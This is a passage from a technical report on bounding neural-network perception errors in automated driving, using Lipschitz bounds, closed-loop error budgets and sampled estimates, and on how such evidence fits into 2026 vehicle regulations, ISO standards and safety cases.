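The old ranges are often wide enough to allow this. In a small example, the old proof limits a neuron to values from 0 to 12. After the input set is enlarged, interval arithmetic gives a maximum of 12.4, so the old proof would no longer apply, but an exact calculation gives only 6.2.

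Cheng and Yan tested these ideas on a one-tenth scale lane-following vehicle. Its network takes a 224 × 224 pixel image and outputs one number that places the next waypoint. They verified only the layers after the convolutions, because the available tools could not handle the whole network. Over four rounds of tuning, checking an enlarged set took 0.16 to 5.27 per cent of the original verification time. Checking a retrained network took 4.19 to 37.52 per cent, counting only the slowest of the checks that can run in parallel.

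These savings came from reusing the layer ranges, which Cheng and Yan computed with the interval tool ReluVal. They reported no separate timing for the Lipschitz step.

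## From stable outputs to safe driving

So far, the 0.10 m tolerance on the lane offset has been an assumption. A manufacturer has to justify it by working backwards from the largest error the vehicle can tolerate without leaving its lane. That limit depends on the controller as well as the network, because a controller can dampen or amplify a perception error.

### An error budget for lane keeping

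A car 1.9 m wide, centred in a 3.5 m lane, has 0.80 m of clearance on each side. Suppose that gusts, bumps and steering delay push it up to 0.30 m off centre even when the controller knows the true offset. That leaves 0.50 m. The manufacturer might allot 40 per cent of this to perception errors and keep the rest for wing mirrors, worn markings and anything it has overlooked. Perception errors may then displace the car by up to 0.20 m.

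If a controller steers the reported offset to zero, a constant error of 0.20 m in that offset displaces the vehicle by a constant 0.20 m. If 0.20 m is the largest displacement allowed and the network is already wrong by up to 0.10 m on the recorded frames, disturbances must add no more than another 0.10 m. The requirement is therefore L·ε ≤ 0.10 m, where L is the network's Lipschitz bound and ε is the maximum size of the input disturbance.

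A varying error can displace the car further if it makes the controller overshoot. If the control loop can amplify an error by a factor of 1.5, the total perception error must stay below 0.20/1.5, or 0.133 m. Subtracting the same 0.10 m leaves 0.033 m for disturbances. The table shows the largest Lipschitz constant that meets each requirement, in metres per unit in the maximum norm.

| Disturbance | Largest change in any pixel value | Largest L, no amplification | Largest L, amplification of 1.5 |
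|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern over the whole image | 1 grey level | 25.5 | 8.5 |
| Sensor noise between two frames of a parked car | 7 grey levels | 3.6 | 1.2 |
| Haze that halves the contrast | 64 grey levels | 0.40 | 0.13 |

The budget also limits where the car can drive. In a 2.75 m lane through roadworks, the car has 0.425 m of clearance on each side, of which 0.125 m remains after control error. Perception's 40 per cent share of that is 0.05 m, which is less than the network's error on undisturbed frames, so the network would exceed its share however low its Lipschitz constant was.

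Errors in other outputs need a conversion into metres. Hsieh, Li and colleagues, in *Verifying Controllers with Vision-based Perception Using Safe Approximate Abstractions*, analyze a small electric car with the Stanley controller, a standard steering rule. Up to a limit, it sets the steering angle to

ψ + arctan(K·d/v)

where ψ is the reported heading difference from the lane, d the reported offset, v the speed and K a gain. Their car drives at 2.8 m/s with K = 0.45. If the network's heading is always wrong by one degree, the car settles where the two terms cancel, which is 0.11 m from the centre. At 28 m/s with the same gain, it would settle 1.1 m from the centre, with its wheels over the line.

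### When displacement makes perception worse

The budget sets the network's error at 0.10 m wherever the car is. But displacement changes the angle of view to a less familiar one, which may increase the error and displace the car further. *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control* (Dean, Matni and colleagues, 2019) gives a condition under which this process stops.

They assume a vehicle with known linear dynamics. In simplified notation, let E₀ be the largest perception error at the training positions, and suppose the error grows by at most S for every metre the car moves away from them. Let D be the car's displacement without perception errors, and let G be the largest factor by which the control loop turns a perception error into displacement. The error e and the total displacement x then satisfy

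e ≤ E₀ + S·x and x ≤ D + G·e

Substituting the first into the second gives

x ≤ (D + G·E₀)/(1 − S·G), provided that S·G < 1

With the budget's values of D = 0.30 m, E₀ = 0.10 m and G = 1.5, and with training positions in the middle of the lane, the car stays within 0.64 m of the centre if S is 0.2. If S is 0.4, the limit is 1.13 m and the car may leave its lane. If S is 0.67 or above, there is no limit. The slope S must also be valid out to the distance x. The corresponding bound on the perception error is (S·D + E₀)/(1 − S·G). The paper's formula omits the S before D, which makes the bound too low whenever S exceeds 1.

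Unlike L, S measures how the error changes with the car's position, so it describes the camera and the network together. The network that always returns 0 m has an L of zero, but its error grows by one metre for every metre of displacement, so S is 1. Perfect stability under pixel changes therefore gives no guarantee here if G is 1 or more.

Dean and colleagues estimate S by sampling. Around each training position they take the largest observed slope Ŝ and add a margin:

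S ≤ Ŝ·(1 + h/t) + Λ·h/t

Here h is the largest distance from any position to the nearest sample, t is a distance beyond which the steepest slope must occur, and Λ is the Lipschitz constant of the error. Nobody knows t or Λ, so in practice S is an estimate. Sampling is still feasible, because the samples have to cover only a few position coordinates instead of millions of pixel values. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (2020) similarly shows that a controller needs an error bound at every point, not just on average, and that the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the dimension.

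Dean and colleagues also prove that, for one class of systems, the condition S·G < 1 can't be relaxed. They construct an error with slope 1/G that makes the loop unstable. In the driving simulator CARLA, they tested a network trained on about 30,000 dashboard images. Controllers designed with the condition kept the car close to the positions in the training data, while standard controllers drove it away from them until perception failed. The simulated car moved like a point whose acceleration the controller sets directly, which is much simpler than a real car.

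### Planning with estimated constants

Chou, Ozay and Berenson (2022), in *Safe Output Feedback Motion Planning from Images via Learned Perception Modules*, handle nonlinear dynamics and use a Lipschitz constant of the perception network itself. They split the perception error into two parts:

error ≤ L·(size of the sensor noise) + error on the noiseless image

For a simulated car with a 48 × 48 pixel camera that also measures depth, the perception network's estimated Lipschitz constant L is 0.05, so Euclidean noise of up to 0.25 adds at most 0.0125 to the error in position and heading. A second constant limits how fast the error on noiseless images changes with the car's state and the obstacle layout. A third limits how strongly a wrong state estimate disturbs the controller.

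The method uses these to compute a tube around each planned path that should contain the real path. The tracking error decays at a rate of 2.5 per second, while the estimation error adds to it at a rate of 3.28 times the size of the estimation error. A constant estimation error can therefore sustain a tracking error about 1.3 times as large, measured in the distances the method uses. The planner accepts a path only if its tube avoids the obstacles and stays within the region where the constants apply.

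The car stayed in its tube in all 150 simulated drives. It left the tube in 90 drives when the planner was instead allowed to leave the region covered by the training data, and in 60 when the planner assumed perfect state estimates. By the (1 − η)ᴺ formula, 150 successes give 99 per cent confidence only that the failure rate for such drives is below about 3 per cent.

The safety theorem assumes that all the constants are valid, but Chou and colleagues obtain them by extreme value estimation, which does not prove them. Their network has about 5,000 hidden neurons, few enough for some of the proof methods described above. These methods could prove a bound on L, though probably one far above 0.05. The other two constants depend on the image renderer and the controller as well as the network. Chou and colleagues list further limits, including that the training images are noiseless and that the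 car must know obstacle positions in advance.

### Computing the tolerance from the requirement

Hsieh and colleagues reverse the calculation. They first compute how large an error the controller can tolerate at each position, then measure how often the lane-detection network LaneNet stays within that limit. The method takes five steps:

1. Divide the car's offsets (up to 1.2 m) and headings (up to 15 degrees) into between 40 and 160 cells.
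2. In each cell, fit a linear formula that predicts LaneNet's typical output from the true offset and heading.
3. Find the largest circle around this prediction in which no output can make the controller increase the tracking error.
4. Put the circles in place of LaneNet and verify the controller's code with CBMC, a program checker.
5. Run LaneNet on at least 300 simulated images per cell and count how many of its outputs fall inside the circle.

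The analysis contains no Lipschitz constant, either proved or estimated. The proof covers the car with the circles in place of the network, and only the last step connects it to LaneNet. On the finest grid, several cells had more than 90 per cent of outputs inside the circle. With 300 images, the true share is at most 6.2 percentage points below the measured share, at 90 per cent confidence.

The match was worst near the lane centre, because a car with almost no tracking error can hardly avoid increasing it. A looser requirement, that the error only stay below a fixed limit, removed this problem, but the match remained poor in two corners of the grid, where the states really are unsafe.

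Hsieh and colleagues warn against reading these percentages as the probability that the car is safe. The controller runs ten times a second, so if each output independently had a 90 per cent chance of being inside its circle, the chance that all 30 outputs in a three-second drive were inside would be only 4 per cent. An output outside its circle may not cause an accident, but the proof no longer covers that drive. The safety requirement is also loose, because it ignores the car's width and counts the car as unsafe only when the centre of its front axle is more than 2.0 m from the centre of a 4.0 m lane.

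Newer methods use larger images and tighter error bounds, but still get those bounds from data. Leeman, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *VISION-SLS*, reduce images of at least 512 × 512 pixels to a few numbers and calibrate an error bound that varies with the vehicle's state. Their controller can then steer towards places where the camera is more informative. They tested it in simulation and on a small ground robot. *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction* (2025) calculates statistical error bounds for separate regions of the state space and works out which states the vehicle can reach. One of its test cases is a tenth-scale racing car with lidar.

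Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, apply a correction while the car is driving. A second network estimates which states could have produced the current perception output, and the controller acts on the riskiest of them. Of 45 simulated cruise-control scenarios that had ended in a safety violation, the correction prevented the violation in 33. Miao and colleagues link the other 12 to estimated sets that did not contain the true state. The correction lengthened the 33 violation-free drives by only 2.8 per cent on average.

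### Errors that stay the same

All these methods bound the perception error in some way, whereas a pixel-level Lipschitz constant only bounds how the output changes. Suppose a detector with a Euclidean Lipschitz constant of 0.0147 and a threshold of 0.50 gives a pedestrian's box a score of 0.20. The detector then provably misses the pedestrian in every image within a radius of 0.30/0.0147, or about 20, of the original. That radius is three times the size of a one-grey-level change across a one-megapixel colour image. Bad weather can cause errors that last as long as the weather does. In one of the rain and fog scenarios that Miao and colleagues show, the detector fails to find the vehicle ahead.

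A network may also ignore information because its training never required it. Cheng and colleagues tried to recognize traffic in adjacent lanes from the last layers of the Audi waypoint network and did hardly better than chance. They suggest that the network had discarded this information because it was irrelevant to the output. A waypoint that does not respond to a car in the next lane is very stable, but relying on it for a lane change would be unsafe.

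A low Lipschitz constant can delay detection. For example, a camera with 20 pixels per degree might view a person 1.7 m tall and 0.5 m wide who differs from the background by 64 grey levels. Adding this person to an empty road changes a colour image by about 9 in the Euclidean norm at 50 m, and about 18 at 25 m. If the relevant box scores 0.10 on the empty road, its score must rise by 0.40 to reach the threshold.

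Suppose the manufacturer requires that the score change by at most 0.10 when every pixel value changes by one grey level, and builds the network with a Lipschitz constant of 0.0147 to ensure this. For the network to detect a person, the person's presence must then change the image by at least 0.40/0.0147, or 27, which happens only within 17 m. At 50 km/h, a car that reacts after one second and brakes at 8 m/s² needs 26 m to stop. Detecting the person at 26 m takes a constant of at least 0.023, so the network can't both meet the manufacturer's requirement and detect the person in time to stop. As with the painted-out pedestrian, the conflict disappears if image changes are measured in the maximum norm.

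### Jumps, drifts and repeated misses

Under the Stanley controller with the settings above, the front of the car moves sideways at about 0.45 m/s for every metre of reported offset. If the reported offset jumps by 0.52 m for a single 0.1-second step, as it could in the brightness network, the car moves about 0.02 m. A persistent error of 0.10 m is within tolerance, but it moves the car nearly 0.10 m within several seconds, about four times as far. The 0.52 m error would have to last about half a second to move the car that far.

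Tracking software widens this difference. Many trackers discard a measurement that is too far from their prediction. With a limit of 0.30 m, a tracker rejects the 0.52 m jump but accepts an error that grows by 0.01 m per frame. At 30 frames per second, that error reaches 0.52 m after 1.7 seconds. Fusing several sensors has a similar effect. Taking the median of three independent offset measurements removes a jump in one of them, but not an error that fog causes in two at once.

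Small jumps in the output matter if the controller calculates speed from successive frames. With L·ε at 0.10 m, the outputs for two disturbed frames can differ by 0.20 m, which at 30 frames per second looks like a sideways speed of 6 m/s.

For missed objects, the length of each gap matters more than the overall miss rate. Two detectors might both miss the car ahead 10 per cent of the time, one for a single frame at a time and the other for three seconds. At 50 km/h, the vehicle travels about 0.5 m during the first kind of gap and 42 m during the second. A tracker that retains objects for half a second after their last detection can bridge the first kind but not the second. Yan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception*, model these gaps with a Markov chain that switches detection on and off at given rates,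 and add random measurement noise. They establish closed-loop stability for a class of such vehicles. A Lipschitz constant gives no information about these rates, because it limits how much outputs can differ between images regardless of when the images occur.

### Is network-level evidence still needed?

If the closed loop absorbs many network errors, a manufacturer could analyze the whole vehicle and skip the network bounds. Hsieh, Misailovic and colleagues (2021) argue for this approach in *Verifying Controllers with Convolutional Neural Network-based Perception*. They point out that a lane is hard to define in terms of pixels, though requiring a car to stay in one is easy. Adversarial images lie close to ordinary ones, so network-level proofs are conservative. The physical world changes smoothly, and a system-level analysis can disregard an occasional wrong output. In their later paper,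 Hsieh and colleagues add that the largest camera images they know of in a formal study of this kind were black and white and had 16 × 16 pixels, whereas LaneNet reads colour images of 512 × 256. The brightness network supports their argument, because its jump is five times the tolerance but barely moves the car if it lasts for one step.

But the same jump is dangerous if the brightness stays at 0.62, for example after a cloud has passed. The reported offset then stays about half a metre too high, and the car drifts by the same distance. A closed-loop test reveals the drift only if it includes such a change in brightness, and even then it doesn't show which component was at fault. Bounds for separate brightness ranges point an engineer directly to the range between 0.60 and 0.61.

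System-level proofs also have to assume something about perception, and none of the closed-loop results above proves its assumption for the real network. More sampling can support the assumption, but Dean and colleagues note that some statistical measures of risk need billions of samples to guarantee 99.999 per cent reliability. A proved Lipschitz bound can replace part of the assumption, the noise term in Chou and colleagues' formula. In the lane-keeping budget, the bound would cover 0.10 m of the 0.20 m allowed for perception error. The other 0.10 m, the error on undisturbed frames, would still come from tests.

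A pixel-level bound cannot replace S, however. Moving the car 1 cm sideways shifts a lane marking 10 m ahead by about one pixel, which can change pixel values at the marking's edge by half the brightness range. With L at 25.5 m per unit in the maximum norm, the bound would allow the reported offset to change by nearly 13 m. The manufacturer still has to measure how the error varies with the car's position.

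Network bounds are easier to reuse when the rest of the vehicle changes. The circles that Hsieh and colleagues compute apply to one controller at one speed on a straight road, so a manufacturer that changes the gain or raises the speed has to compute them again. The network's Lipschitz constant over a given region does not depend on the controller. But Dean and colleagues point out that a new controller changes which images the car encounters, so the manufacturer has to check that the old regions still contain them.

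## How the evidence enters vehicle safety approval

Authorities approve vehicles and automated driving systems, not individual neural networks. A Lipschitz bound is therefore one item in a much larger file, and the manufacturer has to explain which claim it supports. Who reads that file varies by country, and the United States does not require anyone to read it before the vehicle goes on sale.

### The UN rules

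On 24 June 2026, WP.29, the UN's vehicle standards forum, approved the first global rules for automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). The rules have two texts because they fall under two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 falls under a 1958 agreement whose members recognize each other's type approvals, and Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that also suits countries without type approval, such as the United States.

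Regulation No. 185 can take effect at the end of January 2027 at the earliest. The United Nations (2026) notified the treaty's members of the draft on 30 July 2026. If no more than one-fifth of them object within six months, the draft counts as adopted and takes effect immediately. UN News had expected the rules to take effect within about a month, which was too early for this regulation. The regulation will apply to cars, buses, trucks and some light four-wheeled vehicles, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules.

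The manufacturer must operate an audited safety management system, demonstrate that the driving system poses no unreasonable risk, and keep monitoring it after sale. The system must also drive at least as well as a competent human. Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the draft set no single performance metric. According to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), Japan's representative similarly told WP.29 that the rules rely more on the management system, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict test methods and pass/fail criteria.

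A manufacturer may therefore include Lipschitz evidence in its safety case, but it can't expect credit merely for including it. Countries are still working on a guidance document for the new rules. One proposal, in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, would clarify that the guidance's examples are not compulsory and that each safety case needs to be assessed on its own merits. Another, also listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would let manufacturers choose how to compare their system with a human driver, with no preferred approach. The drafting group plans to submit the document to WP.29 in November 2026 for adoption in March 2027.

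The UN working groups have also begun a second phase, with draft amendments due by January 2029. According to GlobalAutoRegs, Japan wants to examine end-to-end systems, in which a single AI model does the whole driving task. Such a system has no separate perception output, so its manufacturer would have to bound the change in the steering command or the planned path instead.

The UK has raised the possibility of approving a supplier's driving system separately from the vehicle. Authorities could then avoid repeating the same assessment for every vehicle type, but the supplier might withhold information. If it withheld the network's weights, others could not recompute a proved bound, although anyone able to run the network could still repeat a sampled estimate.

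### The European Union

Manufacturers can apply for EU approval of fully automated vehicles under *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426*. A national approval authority, or a technical service working for it, assesses the system. According to a recital, these systems are too complex to assess with performance requirements and tests alone, so the manufacturer must also supply documentation showing that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks. A Lipschitz bound would belong in that documentation.

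EU rules have limited fully automated vehicles to 1,500 registrations per type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481*, in force since 24 March 2026, prepares for the removal of this limit for automated valet parking, in which a car parks itself at up to 30 km/h. It lists physical tests, such as placing an object behind a curve or at the foot of a ramp, and leaves the pass/fail criteria to the approval authority. The manufacturer must also have arrangements with its suppliers to ensure that their work meets the safety management requirements. These suppliers would include the supplier of a perception network.

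At low speed, it is easier for a detector to be stable and still detect pedestrians in time. The pedestrian detector discussed earlier, with a Euclidean constant of 0.0147, recognized an adult only within 17 m, which was too late to stop from 50 km/h. From 30 km/h, with the same reaction time and braking, the car stops in about 13 m.

However, the manufacturer must specify the smallest road user the system can detect and react to. A child 0.9 m tall and 0.3 m wide covers about a third of the adult's area in the image. With the same contrast, the network would detect the child only within about 9.5 m, so the car could drive no faster than about 24 km/h.

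### The UK, the United States and China

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the Secretary of State can authorize a vehicle as self-driving in Great Britain if it can travel autonomously, safely and legally. The government must publish safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. In 2025, the government planned to implement the Act in full in the second half of 2027. The Act sets a standard for how the vehicle drives but no numerical limit for its perception network.

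US manufacturers certify their own vehicles, and the proposed global technical regulation would not change that by itself. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that each member of the 1998 agreement should either start its own process to adopt all or part of the text or give written reasons why it cannot. NHTSA asked for comments on whether the draft conflicts with US safety standards.

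On 31 July 2026, NHTSA also invited comments on new voluntary guidance, which may include chapters on safety cases and on verification and validation. The comment period runs until 31 July 2027. Meanwhile, a US manufacturer can keep its Lipschitz evidence in its own files. The evidence might become important if NHTSA investigated a suspected defect.

China published a mandatory national standard, GB 44721:2026, on 30 July 2026, according to GlobalAutoRegs. It applies to new vehicle types from 1 July 2027 and to all types from 1 July 2028. It covers Level 3 systems, which may ask a person to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no human fallback within their operational design domain. China's representative told the UN working group that the national rules follow the draft global regulation but add more detailed provisions.

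### What the standards cover

Regulations leave most technical methods to the manufacturer, which usually turns to industry standards. *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* by Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026) compares eight standards and technical reports, along with the EU's AI Act, and concludes that they do not fully cover the weaknesses of neural networks.

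ISO sells the full texts of the standards below, and the free descriptions do not mention Lipschitz bounds. A manufacturer that wants to cite one of these standards in support of a bound has to check the full text, including the annexes.

| Standard | Subject | Robustness of neural networks | Statistical evidence and numerical limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards caused by faults in electrical and electronic systems | Does not mention deep networks, according to Pavlitska and colleagues | Limits for random hardware failures, but not for errors in a network's output |
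| ISO 21448 | Hazards without a fault, such as a working detector that misses a pedestrian in fog | Covers it among the weaknesses that can lead to a hazard | The manufacturer sets acceptance criteria and can support them with statistics |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | AI in road vehicles | Addresses it directly and recommends measures such as robustness testing and redundancy | No threshold in the public scope |
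| ISO/TS 5083 | Safety of Level 3 and Level 4 driving systems | Not mentioned in the public scope | No threshold in the public scope |
| UL 4600 | Safety cases for autonomous products | Names adversarial weaknesses and requires rigorous justification of safety claims | No pass/fail limits for performance |
| ISO/IEC 24029 | Assessing the robustness of neural networks in any industry | Part 1 surveys statistical, formal and empirical methods; Part 2 covers formal methods | Includes statistical methods; the user chooses the target |

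A proved Lipschitz bound fits most naturally under Part 2 of ISO/IEC 24029, because it comes from a formal method. A manufacturer can use that standard to help justify the method, but not the tolerance, which depends on the vehicle.

ISO/PAS 8800 can link a Lipschitz bound to a claim about a vehicle's safety. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety and artificial intelligence*, it describes properties of AI systems that can support such a claim but does not detail specific methods such as deep neural networks. According to BSI's *Road vehicles safety for automated driving systems design verification and validation*, ISO/TS 5083 covers the whole driving system, from design to the period after deployment.

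ISO 21448 describes how a hazard can arise in a system without a fault. Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues summarize the steps in *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (2024). A triggering condition activates a weakness in a component, the component's output becomes inadequate, and the vehicle may then behave dangerously. In the brightness network, the trigger is a change from 0.60 to 0.62, the weakness is the steep strip, and the inadequate output is the jump of 0.52 m. The vehicle behaves dangerously only if the error lasts long enough to move it out of its lane.

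Clause 11 of ISO 21448 requires the manufacturer to show that the remaining risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable. A proved Lipschitz bound can help show this, but only for scenarios whose images lie inside the region the bound covers.

Pavlitska and colleagues also list the AI Act, which requires robustness for high-risk AI, and describe it as applying to automated driving. The Act exempts vehicles under EU type approval from most of its provisions, but the Commission must take the requirements for high-risk AI into account when it writes future vehicle rules.

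### Brittleness among the safety concerns

Abrecht and colleagues at the supplier Bosch list 14 safety concerns for perception networks, expanded from nine in an earlier paper. Their opening example is a brittle network that misses a stop sign because of an adversarial patch, an image designed to mislead it. They group the concerns by source into four categories: the open world, the data, the network's characteristics, and its analysis and evaluation. This grouping doesn't show which concerns matter most, so it can't support a claim that the industry ranks brittleness first.

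The operational design domain describes roads and weather in words. Abrecht and colleagues also consider it impossible to specify this domain in detail at the level of pixels, but a Lipschitz region is a set of pixel values. A manufacturer that claims stability "in light rain" therefore has to explain how it translated light rain into pixel values and which rainy images it left out.

Pavlitska and colleagues, who work at research institutes rather than a manufacturer, come closer to a ranking. They assess the risk from deliberate attacks on five weaknesses of a generic perception system. They rate the risk "high" in all three attack scenarios for lack of robustness and in both scenarios for lack of generalization. They rate it "medium" or "low" for lack of efficiency, explainability and plausibility. These ratings are the researchers' judgements, not measured accident rates.

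In one scenario from Pavlitska and colleagues, a sticker on a vehicle makes the network detect an empty road. If the sticker covers 50 × 50 pixels and changes each colour channel by 100 grey levels, the Euclidean change is about 34, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. This is about five times the change from shifting every pixel of a one-megapixel colour image by one grey level. A manufacturer could prove stability for the smaller change and still have no evidence about the sticker. For robustness, Pavlitska and colleagues propose robust training, attack detection and monitoring of the training data rather than proofs.

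### A fragment of a safety case

Several published guides set out how to structure a safety argument. MISRA's *Safety assurance argument context for automated driving* (2024) builds on guidelines for the safety case that ISO 26262 requires. *Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments* offers reusable patterns for autonomous systems. *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021) includes a template for a machine-learning component and templates for "defeaters", which are reasons why an argument might fail.

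The original requirement for the brightness network was that a brightness change of up to 0.02 must move the offset by no more than 0.10 m. The manufacturer cannot claim this for the whole brightness range from 0 to 1, because the change from 0.60 to 0.62 moves the offset by more than 0.10 m. Suppose the manufacturer excludes brightness values from 0.58 to 0.63 and programs the vehicle to get the lane position from another source in that range.

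| Part | With a sampled estimate | With a proved bound |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | In 459 tests, raising or lowering the brightness by 0.02 never moved the offset by more than 0.02 m. With 99 per cent confidence, at least 99 per cent of brightness values in the region meet the 0.10 m tolerance. | For every brightness value in the region, a change of up to 0.02 moves the offset by at most 0.02 m, which is within the 0.10 m tolerance. |
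| Context | Stated network release; brightness scaled from 0 to 1; region below 0.58 or above 0.63 | The same |
| Evidence | 459 independent values drawn uniformly from the region, each tested 0.02 above and below | Interval bounds of 1 m per unit on [0, 0.60] and on [0.61, 1] |
| Assumptions | Brightness in service follows the sampled distribution; the offset never falls as brightness rises | The software tool is correct; rounding in the vehicle adds no more than a stated error |
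| Known counter-evidence | From 0.60 to 0.62, the offset moves by 0.52 m, so the region excludes this part of the range | The same |
| Remaining risk | Up to 1 per cent of the region may fail, in unknown places; also the risks in the next column | Larger brightness changes; failure to switch to the other source; a stable but wrong offset |

The manufacturer can't write "always", "at most" or "guaranteed" if it has only the sampled estimate, but it can write "every" if it has the proved bound and states the region and the size of the change in the same sentence.

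The tests rely on the easily overlooked assumption that the offset never falls as brightness rises, because they check only the two ends of the permitted change. Suppose instead that the network added 0.50 m to the offset only between brightness values of 0.3000 and 0.3001. A permitted change from about 4 per cent of the region could reach this spike, so the 99 per cent claim would be false. There would still be about an 87 per cent chance that all 459 tests passed. To remove the assumption, the engineer would have to find the largest change in offset around each sampled value, which itself requires a proof.

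The proved claim doesn't depend on this assumption because the interval bounds cover the values between the ends. The claim also covers changes in both directions, so the vehicle can apply the exclusion to the brightness it measures without needing the undisturbed value.

An assessor should still reject this network, even though the stability claim is true on both sides of the excluded band. The network outputs an offset of 0.58 m at the lower edge of the band and 1.13 m at the upper edge. If the light changes while the car stays in the same position, at least one of these offsets is wrong by 0.27 m or more. That exceeds the 0.20 m that the earlier lane-keeping budget allowed for all perception errors.

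### What an assessor should ask

An assessor can find many common errors without repeating a proof. The following questions cover the parts of a claim that are most often omitted.

| Subject | Question | Answer that should cause concern |
|---|---|---|
| Region | Which inputs does the value cover, and what does the vehicle do outside them? | "The operational design domain", with no definition in terms of the network's input |
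| Region | Did anyone remove inputs before looking for the largest slope? | Yes, and the remaining region has gaps |
| Norm | Which norms and units apply to the input and the output? | A radius of 0.01 with no norm or pixel scale |
| Norm | Which ordinary disturbances are smaller than the radius? | None, not even sensor noise |
| Estimator | Is the value a sampled estimate or a proved upper bound? | "An estimated upper bound" |
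| Estimator | What is the largest slope that a search has found? | Nobody has searched |
| Software tool | Which version and settings produced the value, and who checked them? | The supplier ran it on a few examples |
| Network version | Does the value apply to the rounded and compiled network in the vehicle? | It applies to the network as it was after training |

The assessor can then check that the bound and the perturbation radius use the same pixel scale, multiply them, and compare the result with the tolerance. If a bound of 25 m is per grey level rather than over the full pixel range, a change of one grey level can move the offset by up to 25 m instead of 0.10 m.

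Searching for counterexamples is also worthwhile, even when the file contains a proof. If the assessor finds a slope above the proved bound within the stated region, the proof, the tool or the network version is wrong.

### Confidence in the software tools

Part 8 of ISO 26262 has a procedure for assessing software tools used in development. The manufacturer considers whether a fault in the tool could introduce a safety error or leave one undetected, and how likely other checks are to catch the fault. These two judgments place the tool at one of three confidence levels. A tool at the lowest level needs no qualification. At the higher levels, the manufacturer has to justify its trust in the tool, for example by validating it or by showing that its developers followed a safety standard.

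An unsafe network could be approved if the tool that computes its Lipschitz bound reports a value that is too low. Researchers have already found such faults in a published certifier. An attack search alone doesn't justify much confidence in the tool, because the search can miss wrong certificates.

A separate checking program is better, such as one that performs the eigenvalue check described earlier on LipSDP's matrix. If the checker is sound, a fault in the optimizer can waste time but can't produce a false bound. The manufacturer can then focus its qualification work on the checker, which is much smaller but must also construct the matrix correctly from the weights.

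Sampling tools need checking too. If a faulty random number generator repeats the same 100 values until it has produced 459, the report would give an upper limit of 1 per cent on the share of inputs that fail, at 99 per cent confidence. With only 100 independent values, the correct limit is 4.5 per cent.

According to BSI, ISO/PAS 8800 gives no specific guidelines for software tools that themselves use AI. This gap affects a generative model that defines the input region, because a fault in the model could leave out images that matter, but not a program that multiplies matrix norms, which does not use AI. The UN rules require manufacturers to show that their test environments, including virtual tools, are credible. A simulator that produces frames for a sampled estimate would presumably have to meet that requirement.

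### After a software update

UN Regulation No. 156 requires manufacturers to have a management system for software updates and to determine whether an update affects an approved system. If it does, the approval authority may have to extend the approval or grant a new one. UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), on driver assistance systems, has its own sections on identifying software and modifying an approved vehicle type.

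Retraining a network invalidates its Lipschitz bound, and changes to score thresholds or image processing can also affect the stability claim. To catch such changes, a manufacturer can store the bound with a digital fingerprint of the weights, settings and compiled program. If the fingerprint in the vehicle doesn't match, someone has to review the claim.

The manufacturer doesn't always need a new bound after retraining the network. Given the proved shift of 0.02 m and the allowance for retrained networks described earlier, the claim still holds if no output in the region differs from the old network's output for the same input by more than 0.04 m.

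This allowance covers all updates since the last proof combined. Suppose ten updates each change the output by up to 0.01 m. If the manufacturer compares each update only with the previous version, the shift appears to stay within 0.04 m every time. But the changes can add up to 0.10 m, and the shift could then be as large as 0.22 m. The manufacturer therefore has to compare each update with the version it last proved.

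UN working groups have put system updates and their thresholds on the agenda for the second phase. The Netherlands has also proposed an AI management system, which would cover model development, validation and change control. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the proposal would regulate AI through the manufacturer's organizational processes and avoid the need to reapprove every model update.

An authority would then check that the manufacturer has a reliable process for recalculating its bounds, without examining each new bound. This would make frequent updates easier, but safety would depend on the process including that calculation. In the earlier retraining example, a process that only compared average errors before and after an update would almost certainly have missed the jump in the Lipschitz constant.

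### Monitoring vehicles in service

Clause 13 of ISO 21448 requires field monitoring, and the UN rules require manufacturers to monitor and report how their systems perform after deployment. A proposal for the guidance document, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, would clarify which performance problems count as an unreasonable risk. The proposal refers to deviations or limitations that affect the system's ability to drive within its declared operational design domain. An unstable output might qualify if it makes the car drift, but might not if the tracker filters it out.

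The European Commission has presented possible safety indicators to the UN group. It tested measures such as distance headway, the distance to the vehicle ahead, on driving data with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. Distance headway scored 0.883 for telling crashes from normal driving and time to collision scored 0.832, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Such indicators respond to a perception error only after the error has affected how the car drives.

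A manufacturer can also monitor the assumptions behind its Lipschitz evidence, most usefully by tracking the share of frames outside the verified regions. If that share rises from 2 to 10 per cent over a year, the original claim covers less of the driving than it did at approval. The cause may be a new route or, as Abrecht and colleagues mention, an ageing sensor that changes the data.

Recorded frames can also disprove a bound. Suppose a parked car records two images whose pixel values differ by at most seven grey levels, and both lie in a region with a proved bound of 25.5 m per unit in the maximum norm. The reported offsets can then differ by at most 0.70 m. A difference of 0.90 m would prove that part of the claim is wrong.

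In the United States, NHTSA requires incident reports on automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. In 2026, it sought to reinstate this data collection for three years, with simpler reports that focus on safety-critical information. Incident reports can reveal a pattern of perception failures, but an engineer would need the recorded images and the network version to tell whether instability caused them.

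### Approval files so far

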